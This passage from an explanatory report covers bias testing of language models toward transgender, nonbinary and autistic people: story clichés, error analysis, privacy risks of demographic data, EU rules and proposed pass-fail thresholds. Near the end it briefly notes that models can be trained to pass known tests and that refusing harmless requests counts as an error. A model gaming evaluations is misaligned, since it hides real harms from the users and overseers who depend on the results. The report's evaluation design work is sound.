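Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference on any of the three. The two Gemini models made transition the focus of about 20% of their stories about transgender characters, and the other models did so less often. Most people in the T3 survey wanted this less than half the time, so all the models were within that limit. But 20% is still high for stories about subjects like braces and spaceships, though one of the requests encouraged it by describing a princess who changes into someone else at midnight.

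The researchers found some faults only by reading the answers. GPT-3.5 took "demiman", a nonbinary identity, to mean a man who is half machine. Gemini Flash confused the gender identity "maverique" with "maverick". Both Gemini models used the word "chrysalis", for example as the name of a shop or a planet, only in stories about transgender and nonbinary people.

Characters who were both transgender and fat were extremely rare. The researchers didn't count fat cisgender characters, so they can't say whether the models treat the two groups differently.

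Ungless and colleagues call the trial a "toy example", and its numbers are rough. People checked only about 2% of the judge's labels. The judge was reasonably accurate on most behaviors, scoring 0.75 to 0.88 out of 1 for negative experiences, but much less reliable at detecting ethnicity. Each model also gave only 36 answers per identity phrase. If seven of those focused on transition, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The trial can therefore be used to compare broad categories but not, say, agender people with genderfluid people.

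The method could easily be adapted for autism. A tester could put "autistic" into the same 36 requests and count how many stories include a meltdown, a rare talent or a patient friend who explains things. Repeating the test with "transgender autistic" would show whether clichés about the two groups appear together.

### Identity data can endanger the people it describes

None of these tests needs information about real users, because the people in the prompts are invented. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026) explains that checking how a system performs for different groups usually requires knowing who belongs to them, and that collecting this information can harm people who already face discrimination. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, gives the example of the dating app Grindr. After Grindr shared users'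 HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer people disclosed it on the app.

A drop like that also skews the measurement. If the most vulnerable people stop answering, the data describe those who feel safe answering, and the system may look fairer than it is.

Invented users can't entirely replace real ones. An autistic person may write to a chatbot in a way the testers didn't think of, and get worse answers without mentioning autism. To find out whether this happens, researchers need real conversations and some way of knowing who is autistic. Guessing from people's behavior would be worse than asking, because it could expose someone who has chosen not to tell anyone. Partnership on AI notes that AI systems can already infer LGBTQIA+ identity from search histories and social connections.

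Its Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines advise developers on collecting and using demographic data for fairness tests. Seven equity experts, including specialists in LGBTQIA+ justice, helped with them. The guidelines address dangers such as poor security, using the data for another purpose, and categories that leave people out. The form used for Warrier and colleagues' autism figures had this last problem, because it offered "Transgender" as an alternative to "Male" and "Female".

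Publishing results for small groups can also reveal who is in them. A tester might want separate results for people who are both transgender and autistic, but if an employer had only two such applicants last year, colleagues may work out who they were from the published results. One solution is for an independent organization to recruit volunteers, keep the identity records and give the developer only totals for groups above a minimum size. Combining volunteers from several companies would make more groups large enough to report.

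The EU's data protection rules restrict the use of sensitive data, including health data such as an autism diagnosis or records of transition care. They also list sexual orientation as sensitive, but not gender identity. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when they have no adequate alternative, provided they limit access and delete the data afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models.

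### Who could require separate results

No one is required to run a test just because they are allowed to use the data. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, once they apply, will require developers to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but a chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because it advises someone about after-work drinks.

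Large customers could act sooner. A hospital choosing a model to help manage appointments could refuse to buy one unless the vendor provides separate error rates for transgender and cisgender patients with equally urgent symptoms. Governments can set similar conditions, and the US Department of Energy already requires vendors to test for demographic bias, alongside its rules on ideological neutrality. Public rankings could also help by listing each model's score for the group it serves worst beside its average score.

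A test result matters more if the developer has decided beforehand what would count as failure. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checks models against thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the results affect which safeguards it applies. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card describes no comparable threshold for bias.

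A simple rule would set a maximum error rate and apply it to the top of each group's 95% interval. With a limit of 5%, a model that made two errors in 100 prompts about nonbinary people would fail, because its true error rate could be as high as 7%. A model that made 20 errors in 1,000 prompts would pass, because the top of its interval is about 3%. Both models had an observed error rate of 2%, so the rule rewards developers for testing small groups thoroughly. A rule that required proof of harm before delaying a release would reward them for testing less, since harm is harder to prove with fewer prompts.

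The limit should apply to each group's error rate as well as to the gap between groups, because a developer could close a gap by making the model worse for everyone else. It should also be stricter for errors that do more harm, so sending an urgent patient to the back of the queue should count for more than getting a pronoun wrong in a poem. Developers can train their models to pass any test they know about, so an outside evaluator should keep some of the test prompts secret and replace them regularly.

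Pass marks suit errors that people can agree on, such as wrong pronouns, refusals of harmless requests and false medical claims, but not advice on whether an autistic user should go to a party, because autistic people disagree about the right answer. A developer could still publish how much its model's advice changes when a user discloses autism, and explain why if that figure moves by more than a few percentage points between model versions.
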